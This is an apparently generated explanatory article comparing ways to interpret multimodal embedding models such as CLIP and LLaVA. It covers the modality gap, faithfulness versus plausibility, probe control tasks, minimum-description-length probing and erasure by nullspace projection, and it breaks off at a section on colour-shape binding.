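# Explaining trained multimodal models: probing, attribution and sparse decomposition compared

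## What is a multimodal embedding, and what can be asked about it?

A multimodal embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, a sentence or a sound clip so that people can compare inputs of different kinds, called modalities. The list usually has between several hundred and a few thousand numbers, and researchers treat it as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. These embeddings let people search a photo library by typing a phrase, and chatbots use them to answer questions about pictures.

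Training sets the numbers in an embedding, and nobody decides in advance what any of them should stand for. Post-hoc explanation means trying to make sense of a trained model without changing it. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with designing a model to be readable from the start. Three families of post-hoc methods are relevant to embeddings, and they answer different questions. Probes are small classifiers that test what information a vector holds. Attribution methods divide a model's score among the parts of its input. Decomposition methods rewrite a vector as a sum of a few nameable features.

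### Two encoders and one score

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a dual encoder. One network turns images into vectors, and another, which shares no weights with the first, turns text into vectors of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, which allows N² pairings of an image with a text, only N of them real. Training adjusts both networks so that the real pairs score high and the other N² − N score low. CLIP was trained with a batch size of 32,768, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

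The match score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, that is, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here u · v is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For image i and its true caption, the probability is

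$$P_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau)}$$

and the loss is −log P_i, averaged over the batch and over both directions, from image to text and from text to image. The number τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the softmax favours the leader. CLIP learns it during training, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01. At 0.01 small differences count for a great deal: a caption with similarity 0.30 beats one with 0.25 by a factor of e⁵, about 148 to 1.

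SigLIP, a later dual encoder from Google, uses a different loss from CLIP. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two match. The model multiplies the dot product by a learned scale, adds a learned bias, and passes the result through a sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. This probability can be interpreted on its own, whereas a CLIP probability is meaningful only relative to the other captions being compared. *Efficient and High-Fidelity Omni Modality Retrieval* (2026) lists CLAP as the equivalent two-encoder model for sound and text.

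Comparing one image with several texts already makes a classifier, with no further training. To sort photographs into dogs, cats and horses, a user writes "A photo of a dog.", "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a horse.", embeds all three sentences, and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the photograph's. This is zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories of photograph, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% this way. That equals the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier whose training used 1.28 million labelled examples, and CLIP saw none of those labels. The wording matters. The "A photo of a" template alone added 1.3 percentage points over bare category names, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts added another 3.5. (Bare names can be ambiguous: ImageNet has cranes that fly and cranes that lift steel.)

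Models have improved since. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.0% for its largest model. The arithmetic is the same, though, so anyone explaining these models can treat each sentence vector as the weights of a linear classifier. The score for "dog" is a weighted sum of the entries of the photograph's normalised vector, and all the complexity is in the encoders that produce the vectors.

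Because neither encoder receives the other's input, a photograph gets the same vector whatever question is asked about it. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) lists this as a weakness of dual encoders, along with trouble with compositional relationships and fine visual detail. It also describes newer embedding models that start from a generative model instead.

### Passing the image to a language model

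A generative vision-language model writes text about a picture. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a simple example. It uses a grid of vectors from inside CLIP's image encoder, one for each small patch of the picture, rather than the single summary vector that CLIP compares with captions. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 576 patches per image. A connector then maps each patch vector into the space of the language model's word embeddings. In the first LLaVA, the connector was one matrix of learned weights, W, which turned a patch vector z into the "visual token" Wz. The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question as one sequence and writes its answer word by word.

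Liu and colleagues trained this in two stages, keeping the image encoder frozen throughout. They first trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained W and the language model together.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3-VL, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that follows the same plan with more components. The model's image encoder starts out as SigLIP 2. Its connector is a two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one token, and extra connectors add features from three levels of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model. Training updates only the connector at first, then the whole model, including the image encoder.

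LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder with its weights unchanged, so whatever a researcher establishes about CLIP's patch vectors also holds for the vectors that enter LLaVA's connector. Further training changed Qwen3-VL's encoder, which started as SigLIP 2's, so we can only guess whether findings about SigLIP 2 carry over. In both LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, "the embedding" can mean the patch vectors before the connector, the visual tokens after it, or the new versions of those tokens at each layer of the language model. An explanation of one may not fit the others.

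### The modality gap

Models such as CLIP place images and texts in separate regions of their shared space, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" do not land close together. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found this separation when they embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP. All the vectors have length 1, and the centres of the image and text groups were 0.82 apart. They saw the same separation in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences, and *BiCLIP* (2026) reports it in SigLIP.

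Researchers still disagree about why this gap arises. Liang and colleagues argue that a network with random weights confines its outputs to a narrow cone, that two networks start with different cones, and that contrastive training keeps them apart. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, found that a gap opens even when training starts without one. They attribute it to captions, which mention one or two objects and leave out most of what the image shows. The image encoder has no information about which part the caption will mention, so it cannot produce a perfect match.

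Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, then removed text altogether. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed both of them pictures of handwritten digits. The two sets of vectors still ended up 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, compared with 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09. So a low temperature can open a gap that neither captions nor different starting weights could have caused. The experiment doesn't rule out that captions contribute to CLIP's gap, because the two encoders received differently rotated, cropped and noisy versions of each digit. Here too, neither vector could be fully predicted from the other's input.

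It is also not obvious that the gap does harm. Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that a larger gap went with slightly better performance, but larger models also perform better, and the relation reversed once they controlled for such factors. How the gap is closed seems to matter more than whether it is closed. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on captioned photographs and found that raising the temperature closed the gap but cut zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 51.9% to 15.5%. A small change to the training loss also closed most of the gap, and accuracy rose to 54.0%.

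The gap affects how these vectors can be interpreted. The vector for "dog" is a direction along which dog photographs score higher than other photographs, not the place where those photographs lie. Schrodi and colleagues also compared, class by class, which other classes lie nearest among the image vectors and which lie nearest among the text vectors. On subsets of ImageNet, the two orderings disagreed by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is what two unrelated orderings would give. Looking up the words closest to an image vector therefore means comparing positions in two differently arranged spaces. Shifting one cloud of vectors onto the other does not fix this. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) attributes most, but not all, of the gap to the difference between the two centres.

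### One photograph, three explanations

Suppose three researchers study the CLIP embedding of a photograph captioned "a dog running on a beach".

One of them trains a probe. She collects several thousand other photographs, some with dogs and some without, computes their embeddings, and fits a small classifier to separate the two groups. It classifies, say, 97% of unseen photographs correctly, and it labels this one "dog". She concludes that "dog" can be read from the vector. Her evidence comes mostly from the collection of photographs and very little from this one.

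Her colleague makes a saliency map. He takes the match score between this photograph and this caption, say 0.31, and divides the credit for it among the pixels. The map is a coloured overlay, with the dog's body in red and perhaps a strip of wet sand too. With the caption "a sunny day at the coast", he would be explaining a different score, so he should expect a different map.

The third researcher runs a decomposition, which needs no caption, and gets a short list of concepts with strengths: "dog" 0.22, "beach" 0.17, "running" 0.09, "snapshot" 0.04. The method in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) produces lists of this kind, and the paper shows the top seven concepts for each example image. Some concepts don't name an object, such as "macro shot" for one image and "blackandwhite bw" for another.

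All three results look like the statement "CLIP sees the dog". Underneath are four different claims:

1. Information about the dog is present in the embedding.
2. The model uses that information when it computes a score or an answer.
3. The dog's pixels caused this photograph's score with this caption.
4. "Dog" is a unit of the model's own representation, one of the pieces with which the network itself works.

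An embedding can contain information that a task does not use, as the modality gap shows. Mager and colleagues trained a probe on their fine-tuned CLIP to tell whether a vector came from an image or a text, and it was right 99.98% of the time. But when CLIP picks a caption for a photograph, every candidate is a text. Any component that all the texts share adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so the softmax cancels it and it does not affect the choice. Trying to delete the gap can still do damage. When Schrodi and colleagues set the dimensions that differ most between modalities to zero and rescaled the vectors, performance dropped sharply before it partly recovered, because the operation changed which texts lay nearest to which images. Generative models may also leave information unused. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) argues that they fail to use visual representations for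 text. Because a probe can learn the task itself rather than reveal what the embedding encodes, researchers also run control tasks with random labels.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and observe the output. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes linear probing as a passive diagnostic and causal tracing as an active intervention.

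Even a model that uses dog information in general may not have relied on it here, since the beach could account for most of the 0.31. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a medical model that predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. In this example, the prediction depends on the phrase "common cold", and the X-ray contributes nothing. Yet a heat map marks the lungs on the X-ray and separate highlighting marks symptoms in the notes, so both explanations look sensible. Attention weights, which record how strongly one part of a network draws on another, don't solve this problem, because masking a region with high attention can leave the prediction unchanged.

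The fourth claim, about units, is the hardest to establish. A vector can equal many different weighted sums, just as 12 is 7 + 5 and also 10 + 2. A list of features that adds up to nearly the right vector is therefore a workable description of it, but another list may work equally well. The network might also use information about dogs while spreading it over many directions, none of which anyone would name "dog". The claim about units would then be false, even though the information is present and in use.

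### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the plausibility of an explanation from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. For an embedding model, a faithful explanation shows what the computation depends on. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In the worst case they describe, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it.

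They also invent a text classifier whose heat maps mark random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who see the maps make better decisions because they can take an odd-looking map as a sign of an error, even though the maps always misstate what the classifier relied on. So neither users' approval nor an improvement in their work is evidence that an explanation is faithful.

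The red patch on the dog deserves the same suspicion. It looks right because a person asked about the caption would look at the dog, but an ordinary dog detector could draw the same patch without any access to CLIP. A map that marked only the sand would look wrong, yet it might be the faithful one. If so, it would also be more useful, because it would show that the model scores dog captions by the backgrounds that usually accompany them.

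There is no record of a model's true reasons to check an explanation against, so researchers use indirect tests, such as erasing the region the explanation marks and measuring how far the score falls. These tests rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can therefore vary across tasks and models, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

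I would add the claim itself to that list, because the same result can support one claim and be misleading about another. The 97% probe is good evidence that "dog" can be read from the vector, but it doesn't address why CLIP matched this photograph to this caption.

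## What does a high probe score establish?

To build the dog probe that classified 97% of unseen photographs correctly, the researcher froze the model's weights, embedded her photographs and labelled each one "dog" or "no dog". She then fitted a classifier to some of the embeddings and measured its accuracy on the rest. She had to test it on held-out photographs because a CLIP embedding has hundreds of entries, and a classifier with a weight for each entry can separate a few hundred training photographs even if their labels are random.

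For an embedding h, the usual probe is

$$p(\text{dog} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ is the same sigmoid that SigLIP uses. Training adjusts the weights w and the bias b and nothing else. With K labels instead of two, the weights form a matrix A with one row per label, and softmax(Ah + b) gives the K probabilities. A probe of this kind is linear: it draws a flat boundary through the embedding space and calls everything on one side a dog. CLIP's zero-shot classifier has the same form, except that its weights come from a sentence vector and not from labelled photographs.

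Researchers prefer linear probes because they can do little work of their own. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the practice to Alain and Bengio, who fitted linear classifiers to the intermediate layers of a network to measure how easily each layer's output gives up the information a task needs. The layers of a network also start by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so whatever a linear probe can read, the next layer could read too. (Whether it does is a separate matter, which needs other experiments.)

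Using a linear probe assumes that the property lies along a direction in the space, and some properties don't. Suppose an embedding has one entry for the colour of a picture's left-hand object, +1 for red and −1 for blue, and another for the right-hand object. The colours match when the product of the two entries is positive. No weighted sum of the entries can compute this, although the vector contains all the information needed. The same survey describes a probe with a non-linear kernel that recovered sentence syntax more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

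### The probe may have learned the task by itself

A high probe score can come from the probe's own learning rather than from anything particular about the embedding. A large network can learn to recognise dogs from a photograph's pixels because the pixels contain the necessary information, but its success doesn't show anything special about how pixels represent dogs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a vector preserves its whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

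Their remedy is a control task. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, from a set of 45 tags. The vectors came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word in its sentence. For the control, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and then kept it fixed. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, "dog" counted as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such a task. The probe has to work out which word a vector stands for and memorise that word's tag. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

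$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

They compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one or two hidden layers between the vector and the answer:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
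| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the first network more than a million, but almost all the extra capacity goes into fitting random tags. A network that can memorise an arbitrary tag for nearly every word could have learned the real tags in the same way, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it had little effect on memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did help, and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

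Even a linear probe memorises a great deal, as its 71.2% accuracy on the control task shows, because ELMo's vectors make it easy to tell which word is which. This can distort comparisons between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was lower on the first, at 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get some of their accuracy from recognising words, which is harder to do from the second.

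Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task, not a percentage, so it can be negative or exceed the real score. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), probes on text models predicted two properties of a word's place in the syntax tree. Selectivity rose steadily during the model's training but stayed below zero throughout, because memorising one random value per word was easier than predicting the true one. The same paper includes tasks whose test items never occur in the training set. On these tasks the control probe does worse than guessing the average, so its score is negative, and subtracting it makes selectivity higher than the real score. Reporting both the real and control scores avoids confusion.

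### Untrained models and message lengths

Another baseline fits the same probe, with the same labels, to vectors from a network with random weights. The probe's score can't be due to anything the network learned, yet it is often very high. When Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors, a linear probe reached 96.3% on part-of-speech tags, 0.3 points below its score on ELMo's second layer. A random network preserves most of the information in its input, so a probe can still identify the word and guess its tag. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer.

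Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how easily a probe gets its answers. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at p = 0.99. Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message length must also account for it.

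One way to do this, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block, 0.1% of the data, with no help from any probe, which costs log₂ K bits per label. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. Call the blocks B₁, B₂ and so on up to the last, number S, and let |B₁| be the number of labels in the first. The total is

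$$L = |B_1| \log_2 K - \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{(h,\,y) \in B_j} \log_2 q_j(y \mid h)$$

where qⱼ(y | h) is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before Bⱼ gives to the label y of the vector h. If the vectors hold the labels in a simple form, the probe gets good early and the later blocks are cheap. The other way, the variational code, counts the bits needed for the probe's weights and adds the bits for the labels. It gave nearly the same rankings.

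The benefit of measuring message length is clearest on ELMo's lowest layer, where each word has the same vector in every sentence. There the two-hidden-layer probe scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the message for the random tags was much longer, at 267 kilobits against 163 for the real ones. On the next layer up, the random tags took 470 kilobits and the real tags 85. The variational method also prunes units the probe doesn't need. On the lowest layer, it left hidden layers of 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

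Message length was more stable than accuracy. With one random seed the probe scored 97.48% on ELMo's first layer and 97.31% on the second, and with another seed it scored 97.38% and 97.48%, so the higher-scoring layer changed with the seed. The ranking by message length stayed the same across seeds. Message length also separated trained from random networks more sharply. On a phrase-labelling task, the probe scored 86.4% on ELMo and 77.6% on a version with random weights, while the message length, measured with online coding, was 570 kilobits for ELMo and 1,081 for the random version.

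An untrained network is sometimes too weak a baseline for probes of multimodal models. *A failure of Imagination* trained probes to count the rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing from the hidden states of language models that had read only the drawing's code. The models were Qwen-2.5-VL, Pixtral and the text-only language models they were built from. All the probes clearly beat the same probes on a randomly initialised decoder. But the text-only models scored about as well as the multimodal ones, so vision training had added next to nothing. Without the text-only comparison, a reader might have concluded that vision training had taught the models to visualise.

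### Unseen categories

A third safeguard is to test the probe on object categories that were not in its training data. In *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2020) tested whether language models trained only on text represent anything that corresponds to how objects look. Their probe, a small recurrent network, took a language model's vectors for a word in a caption, such as "kite", and produced a vector that should match the picture of that kite more closely than other pictures. They measured how often the closest match showed the right kind of object, even if it was not the exact picture. They trained the probe on 1,400 object categories and held out 200 for testing.

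They also applied the control task to pictures by permuting the visual targets, so that each category was paired with pictures of another, such as "cat" with pictures of dogs and "dog" with pictures of trees. On new pictures from categories seen in training, the probe found the right category 90.4% of the time with BERT, a text-only model, and 41.3% of the time in the control, so it had memorised much of the arbitrary pairing. On the 200 categories it had not seen, the probe still reached 88.1% with BERT, but the control fell to 3.0%, about chance, because the pairings learned in training don't predict the new ones.

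This is stronger evidence than either control alone would give, because the probe had to learn a correspondence that carries over to new objects. Studies of text models use the same idea. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists it among the standard checks for probes of moral content. The researcher removes every training pair that contains a given word, such as "betray", and tests the probe on those pairs.

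### When the caption gives the answer away

All these checks test whether the answer came from the embedding or from the probe itself. When the embedding is computed from a picture and a caption, we also need to determine which of the two the answer came from.

Dahlgren Lindström, Bensch and colleagues (2021) ran into this in three ways in *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties*. They probed VSE++, VSE-C and HAL, three models that embed images and captions separately, on COCO, a collection of photographs with at least five human-written captions each. The probes received the image vector, the caption vector, or the two merged.

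One task was to identify which of 80 kinds of object a photograph showed. Captions also name objects, so the task doesn't test vision alone. With VSE++ and a one-hidden-layer probe, the image vector scored 75.3%, the caption vector 86.2%, and the two concatenated 91.1%. The fair measure of the picture's contribution is the 4.9 points it adds to the caption vector's score.

Another task was to classify photographs into six ranges by the number of objects they show. The best probe on any embedding reached 68.3%, but a classifier that always chose the lowest range would score 60.5%, because that share of the test photographs falls in it.

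The remaining task, which was meant to require the picture, was to detect whether somebody had changed a word in the caption, such as "a young man" to "a young mime". The altered sentences sounded odd, so VSE-C's caption vector alone gave 76.3%, and adding the image raised this only to 77.6%. BERT, with no access to any picture, did best at 81.6%, even though Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues had used BERT to choose the most natural-sounding replacements. HAL's image vector, which cannot contain any information about an edited caption, scored 53.3%, where guessing gives 50.2%. The researchers take this as a sign that the probe had learned something other than the task.

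Studies of models that process images and text together found a similar bias towards text. In *Behind the Scene*, Cao, Gan and colleagues (2020) built one of the first sets of probing tasks for such models and observed that the models attended more to text than to images. In *Are Vision-Language Transformers Learning Multimodal Representations?*, Salin, Farah and colleagues (2022) used new datasets designed to limit shortcuts. The models they tested combined the two modalities to understand colour, but seemed to rely on regularities in the text for the size and position of objects. Slides from the same project, *Sondage des représentations Vision-Langage* (Farah, 2021), list the controls: linear probes, images paired with the wrong captions, and single-modality models (BERT for text, ResNet and ViT for images) as reference points. If a probe does as well with the wrong image as with the right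 one, the image was not contributing to its score.

### Controls in recent studies

Control tasks are now routine for multimodal models, but many are weaker than the original design. In *CARD* (2026), probes on vision-language models predicted whether a character in a scene holds a true or a false belief. They scored between 91.6% and 100% on the real labels and between 47.4% and 52.0% on random ones, so selectivity was at least 43 points in every case. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a random answer letter, A to D, to each question of a visual benchmark. Its probes showed selectivity above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer, and under 10 at an earlier position that was supposed to hold visual reasoning. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), probes at three stages of LLaVA-NeXT scored between 22.5% and 25.4% on the control version of a spatial task.

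If every question gets its own random letter, nothing a probe memorises in training helps with a new question. Even a huge network would score about 25%, so subtracting the control score is nearly the same as subtracting chance. This control can expose a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't measure how much the probe could learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in the test sentences, so a probe could score well by memorising the tags. The permuted categories of Ilharco and colleagues also measured what a probe could learn, since cats in the test set were paired with the same category as in training.

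The more demanding approach is to identify what a probe might exploit and design the control around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for text models. Its probes predict which hidden states from a step-by-step solution lead to the right answer when copied into a run without the steps. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only through position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this second control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

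Controls on the input can show whether a probe's accuracy depends on the picture or the text. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports probes that predict, from an object's visual tokens, whether the text prompt refers to that object. With a prompt that set the task, accuracy rose from chance in the early layers to a peak in the middle and late ones. Accuracy stayed at chance when the researchers replaced the prompt with an empty string, a description of all the objects with no question, or a description of objects that weren't there. The pictures didn't change, so the probe must have used information that the task prompt had added to the visual tokens. *CARD* controls for the opposite risk by keeping the picture and caption the same for both answers, which shows how much a probe can get from the clause about the belief alone.

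Benchmark designers can check for guessable questions more directly. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered the questions without the images and got between 1% and 9% right.

Imbalanced datasets can still make a probe's accuracy misleading. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a vision-language model is about to answer correctly. On one group of questions given to InternVL3, the probe's accuracy was 73.5%, but the model got only 14% of those questions right, so always predicting "wrong" would have scored 86%. The probe's area under the curve, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.470, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

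### What a controlled score supports

With images and text, high selectivity is weaker evidence than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests. The review takes it to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". However, a probe for dogs would easily pass a control task if the caption vector encoded the word "dog", or if the image vector encoded lawns and most dogs in the collection stood on one. *Excess Separability* (2026) is more careful and treats accuracy as meaningful only relative to a declared control. It also adds a control that suits multimodal data well, the strongest classifier anyone can build from the surface differences between the two groups of examples.

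The researcher with the dog probe can therefore claim that a linear classifier recovers "dog" from CLIP's embeddings of new photographs better than it does from an untrained encoder's, and better than a classifier that uses only colours and backgrounds. She can also claim that this holds for breeds and settings absent from its training data. CLIP's image embeddings don't include captions, so she doesn't need to check whether a caption leaked the label, as she would with LLaVA's hidden states. This is a solid claim about what the embedding contains and how accessible that information is, but it is narrower than "CLIP understands dogs".

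Low scores are harder to interpret. In experiments by Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, a linear probe on BERT's caption vectors named the object in the photograph 36.5% of the time, while a probe with one hidden layer was right 87.8% of the time. Perhaps BERT holds the answer in a form that no linear boundary can separate, or perhaps the larger probe learned to work out the answer from other information in the vectors. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the 36.5% score doesn't show that the information is missing.

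*Localization vs. Semantics* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives another example in its ImageNet results for MAE and MoCo v3, two vision models trained on images without text. With a linear probe, MoCo v3 scores 76.7% and MAE 68.0%. When training adjusts the whole encoder, MAE is slightly ahead, 83.6% to 83.2%. This fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so MAE's higher score doesn't prove that its original vectors contained the category information. It does show that MAE's poor linear score was a bad guide to how well its encoder could perform after fine-tuning.

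A low score may also mean that the researcher probed the wrong layer. In *A failure of Imagination* the probes did best on the middle layers and worse again towards the end, so probing only the last layer would have underrated the model. Ambiguous labels can lower the score too. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues note that the same photograph may show dozens of sheep or a single herd, so a probe that predicts one herd is marked wrong if the annotator counted sheep.

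A probe can also score at chance because it has too little data. Control tasks test whether a positive result can be trusted. For negative results, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives a threshold below which a linear probe would score at chance whether or not the property was there.

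## Does the model use what a probe finds?

Even if the dog probe passes every control, CLIP's scores may not depend on the information the probe reads. A layer of a network, like a probe, takes weighted sums of a vector's entries. With weights r and vector h, each sum is r · h, so any part of h at right angles to r adds zero. Suppose a vector has two entries, the first recording whether a photograph shows a dog and the second whether it shows an indoor scene. A probe can read the dog entry perfectly, but a layer with weights (0, 1) gives the same output for every indoor photograph, with or without a dog.

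When CLIP chooses between two captions with vectors t₁ and t₂, it picks the first if u · (t₁ − t₂) is positive, where u is the image vector. Only the component of u along t₁ − t₂ therefore affects the choice.

Training puts little pressure on a model to remove unused information, because the loss depends on the model's outputs and extra information doesn't increase it. In addition, LLaVA's image encoder came from CLIP, which was not trained to answer questions.

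### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property from a model's vectors and measuring what the model could still do. They worked with BERT, which predicts words from their context. If a linear probe for a property has weights w, this step removes what the probe reads:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

The new vector h′ has no component along w, so the probe gives the same output for every input. But a second probe can often find the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained another probe on these vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than one point. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the resulting vectors to BERT's final word-prediction layer.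 As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before (%) | Directions removed | Words right after erasure (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

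BERT predicted 94% of words correctly when its vectors were intact. Erasing part of speech reduced this accuracy far more than removing 264 random directions did, which suggests that BERT uses part of speech. A probe identified phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label, yet erasing this information improved word prediction by 0.2 points. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasure reduced word prediction accuracy.

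These results hold for one layer and one way of running the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The words were also visible in the input, so predicting them was close to copying. When the researchers hid the words, as BERT's training does, erasing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

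### What erasure cannot settle

Erasing grammatical roles destroyed word prediction, but so did removing 738 random directions from the 768-dimensional vector, which is unsurprising because so few directions remained. Elazar and colleagues then supplied the erased label as an extra input and retrained the final layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so erasing the roles must have removed other information too.

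Later work found the same problem in milder cases. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that prevents any linear probe from recovering a property while changing the vectors as little as possible, and repeated the part-of-speech experiment. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common label. Erasing part of speech with INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas with LEACE the effect was mainly at layer 11, so the choice of method changed the conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech.

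Erasure can also suggest that a model uses a concept when it doesn't. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) trained classifiers that did not rely on a given concept, and erasing that concept with INLP still lowered their accuracy. Each probe's direction mixed features of the concept with features of the classifier's real task, so projecting out one direction after another eventually destroyed both.

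Making a property completely unpredictable may be the wrong goal. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives a toy example with verb number (singular or plural). If some verbs occur mostly in the singular, a verb's identity still predicts its number after an eraser has removed the number direction exactly. To make number unpredictable, the eraser would have to delete the verb's identity too, and in the example nothing would be left. Similarly, if most of the dogs in a photo collection stand on grass, an eraser that must make dogs unpredictable has to delete the grass as well, and a drop in CLIP's accuracy might come from the missing grass.

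An unchanged output is also ambiguous, because INLP leaves behind any property stored in a form that no linear probe can read, and later layers may still use it. Stronger erasure methods can remove such information, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that more powerful interventions may do more damage to everything else in the vector.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

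One test leaves the vectors unchanged and compares what a probe predicts from them with what the model does on the same inputs. CLIP suits this test because it has a known weakness in matching colors to shapes. Given an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, it often scores the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle" as high as the correct one.

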